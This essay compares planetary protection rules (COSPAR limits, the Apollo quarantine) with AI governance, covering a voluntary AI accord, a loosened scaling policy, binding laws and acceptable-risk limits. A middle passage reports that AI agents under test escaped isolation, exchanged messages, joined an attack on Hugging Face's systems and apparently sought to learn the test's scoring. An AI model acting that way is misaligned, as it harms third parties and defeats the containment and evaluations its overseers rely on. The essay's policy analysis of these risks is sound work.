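On 29 September 2026, the day COSPAR's Panel endorsed its proposal for Mars, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

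COSPAR's policy is voluntary too. In Smithsonian Magazine's *When Humans Begin Colonizing Other Planets, Who Should Be in Charge?*, Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, said peer pressure had worked until then. Space agencies reinforced that pressure by turning COSPAR's guidelines into rules for projects whose budgets and launches they controlled. An AI company that signs the accord still controls its own budget and decides when to release its models.

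Legal power also helped to create the Apollo quarantine. According to Ray, NASA told Senator Margaret Chase Smith in 1963 that it had no plan for contamination from alien life. By 1966 it needed a quarantine laboratory to satisfy the Public Health Service and the Department of Agriculture. When Congress left the laboratory out of the budget, NASA assessed 27 existing facilities, concluded that it needed its own and asked Congress again. The House then approved the money by 349 votes to 10. A regulator would have similar influence over an AI company that needed its approval to release a model.

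The accord provides for outside auditors, whereas COSPAR cannot inspect spacecraft. But COSPAR sets the same spore limit for every ordinary Mars lander, while AI developers have written different safety frameworks, so two companies could pass their audits while taking very different precautions.

### Weakening a rule because of a rival

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

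Bruce Murray and his colleagues made a similar argument about Soviet spacecraft in 1967. Carl Sagan's group replied that American precautions were still worth taking, but that reply is less convincing for AI. Cleaning American spacecraft did not make Soviet ones dirtier, whereas if a careful AI company pauses, a less careful competitor may gain customers, staff and influence.

That is a serious reason not to promise an unconditional pause. However, Murray's group was wrong about the Soviet probe Zond 2, which shows how easy it is to misjudge a secretive rival, and AI companies also keep much of their work secret. If a company makes its precautions depend on its competitors, it should say how it judges their progress and what evidence would make it restore the stricter rule.

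COSPAR takes a firmer position on crewed missions to Mars, saying that guidelines for later missions "should not be relaxed without scientific review, justification, and consensus". Under that wording, competition alone would not justify relaxing them. But COSPAR cannot enforce this, and in 2020 NASA relaxed its own rules for the Moon without waiting for COSPAR.

### Harm to people, incidents and binding law

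Most of COSPAR's numerical limits protect scientific knowledge. The AI disasters that worry regulators would injure people who had no part in developing the technology, so they more closely resemble back contamination, in which returning spacecraft contaminate Earth. Planetary protection has its worst record on back contamination, which weakens the precedent. Apollo's containment leaked, and COSPAR still sets no numerical limit on the chance of releasing unsterilized Martian material on Earth.

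AI regulators also have evidence of actual harm, which planetary protection has always lacked. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked.

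The break-in was much more informative than Apollo's torn gloves, because the agents at OpenAI attacked another company when their isolation failed, whereas there were no lunar microbes to escape when containment failed in Houston. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios.

AI rules are therefore only partly anticipatory. Developers can learn from real incidents how isolation and monitoring fail, as regulators in other industries learn from accidents. But no AI catastrophe has happened yet, and smaller incidents are an imperfect guide to one. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, shows that agents can get out of a test environment, but it doesn't establish how likely an AI system is to cause mass deaths.

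The European Union and some American states already have binding AI laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. AI regulation is ahead of private spaceflight regulation in this respect, because no American agency has clear authority over what a private spacecraft does between launch and re-entry.

Governments can still loosen binding rules. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the European Union had postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators had to change the law in public to do this, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy at any time.

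### Agreeing on a limit early

The best argument for using planetary protection as a precedent is that experts agreed on an acceptable risk before they could measure the danger, then kept an agreed standard for decades. COSPAR set limits in 1964, when scientists' estimates of the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars ranged from 1 in 100 to near certainty. Rival powers accepted those limits, at least in principle. The surface limit for ordinary Mars landers has been in place since 1994. In 2026, NASA and COSPAR's Panel both returned to the figure of 1 in 10,000.

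AI has the opposite problem. AI Impacts found many estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but few attempts to say how much risk would be acceptable. In a survey it cited, the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 to 10%. The table compares proposed limits for several dangers.

| Proposed by | Danger | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Compton, Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb destroys life on Earth | About 3 in 1 million |
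| COSPAR subcommittee, 1966 | Spacecraft contaminate a planet of biological interest | 1 in 1,000 over the period of exploration |
| Physicists at CERN, 1999 | An American particle collider destroys the Earth | 2 in 100 million |
| Adrian Kent, physicist, 2000 | The same collider destroys the Earth | 1 in 1 quadrillion per year |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | AI causes human extinction | Perhaps 2 in 100, if AI could answer humanity's greatest questions |

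Compton's figure comes from a conversation that the novelist Pearl Buck described years later, and his colleague Hans Bethe denied that any such probability existed. COSPAR's figure is not directly comparable with the others, because contaminating Mars would not kill anyone. A limit of 1 in 1,000 that was reasonable for Mars would be far too loose for human extinction.

Kent argued that experts should agree on acceptable limits well before a risky experiment, and that the debate should include experts with no stake in it. COSPAR followed the advice about early agreement better than the advice about independent experts, since space agencies have always helped to write its rules. Early agreement was easier because a small group of scientists did the work and no company had a business on other planets to defend.

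COSPAR and its scientific aims have lasted better than its contamination limits, since it has changed both the kind of limit and many of the numbers.

### The price of compliance

The best argument against the precedent is that COSPAR's rules seldom required a space agency to give up something it badly wanted. Ray compares the $8.1 million construction cost of Apollo's quarantine laboratory with the roughly $24 billion the United States spent on Apollo through 1969. The building was about 0.03% of the total, although quarantine had other costs. Sterilizing Viking cost much more, perhaps 5 to 15% of the mission's budget, but it also protected the landers' own experiments.

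Even when rules cost little overall, NASA often changed them once they threatened a mission, as it did with Ranger and Apollo 11. Crewed missions to Mars could make strict compliance impossible, and private missions may have no scientific reason to pay for it. Both NASA and COSPAR's Panel moved towards more flexible rules as those missions came closer.

Planetary protection rules have sometimes constrained missions. NASA kept Curiosity away from streaks on Mars that scientists wanted to examine, and it baked the Viking landers to sterilize them despite the expense. But in both cases the same government agency set the requirement, paid for the mission and wanted to protect the science.

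Limits become expensive for AI companies much earlier than they did for space missions. Delaying a model can cost a company sales and investment, and there are more serious competitors in AI than there were space powers in 1964. Planetary protection therefore offers little evidence that companies will obey voluntary limits when these become expensive, and its recent history suggests that they may not. It is more useful as a guide to setting limits.

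### What AI regulators can still use

It is too late to agree on AI limits before companies have a commercial interest in them. Regulators can still settle a limit before a particular model is trained, when no developer knows whether its next model will exceed it. This helps even in a fast-moving industry, because a company with a finished model has much more reason to argue for a higher limit.

AI rules can also separate the people who estimate the danger from those who want to proceed, as NASA partly does for missions to icy worlds. An AI developer could describe its own safeguards while outside evaluators estimated how much harm the model could do without those safeguards. Commercial pressure makes this separation more important for AI than for planetary protection.

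Publishing the reasoning behind a limit would help too, because outsiders could correct it, as one did with Sagan and Coleman's calculation. AI companies have trade secrets, and some details of dangerous capabilities should stay private. But a company can usually publish the risk it considers acceptable, the tests it relies on and the result that would make it stop.

Regulators should also define the harm early. The Outer Space Treaty has required states to avoid "harmful contamination" since 1967, but *What We Could Lose by Trying to Make Mars Habitable* reports that scientists at COSPAR's assembly in August 2026 had only begun discussing how to define it more clearly for Mars. The vague term helped governments agree but left them no clear way to judge a dispute. Words such as "catastrophic" could cause the same problem in AI rules, especially once a company has a product that depends on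 the definition.

AI regulators have a better chance than COSPAR of correcting their rules with evidence. The biologists who worked on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, are a useful model. According to AI Impacts, a committee of biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments in 1974. A conference the next year agreed on strict guidelines, and the US National Institutes of Health made them a condition of funding. Scientists gradually relaxed many of the guidelines as the research proved mostly safe.

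AI developers can repeat tests, examine failed safeguards and share incident reports, whereas COSPAR has had no such results from Mars to learn from. The developers' rules could state in advance which results would justify loosening a limit and which would require tightening it.
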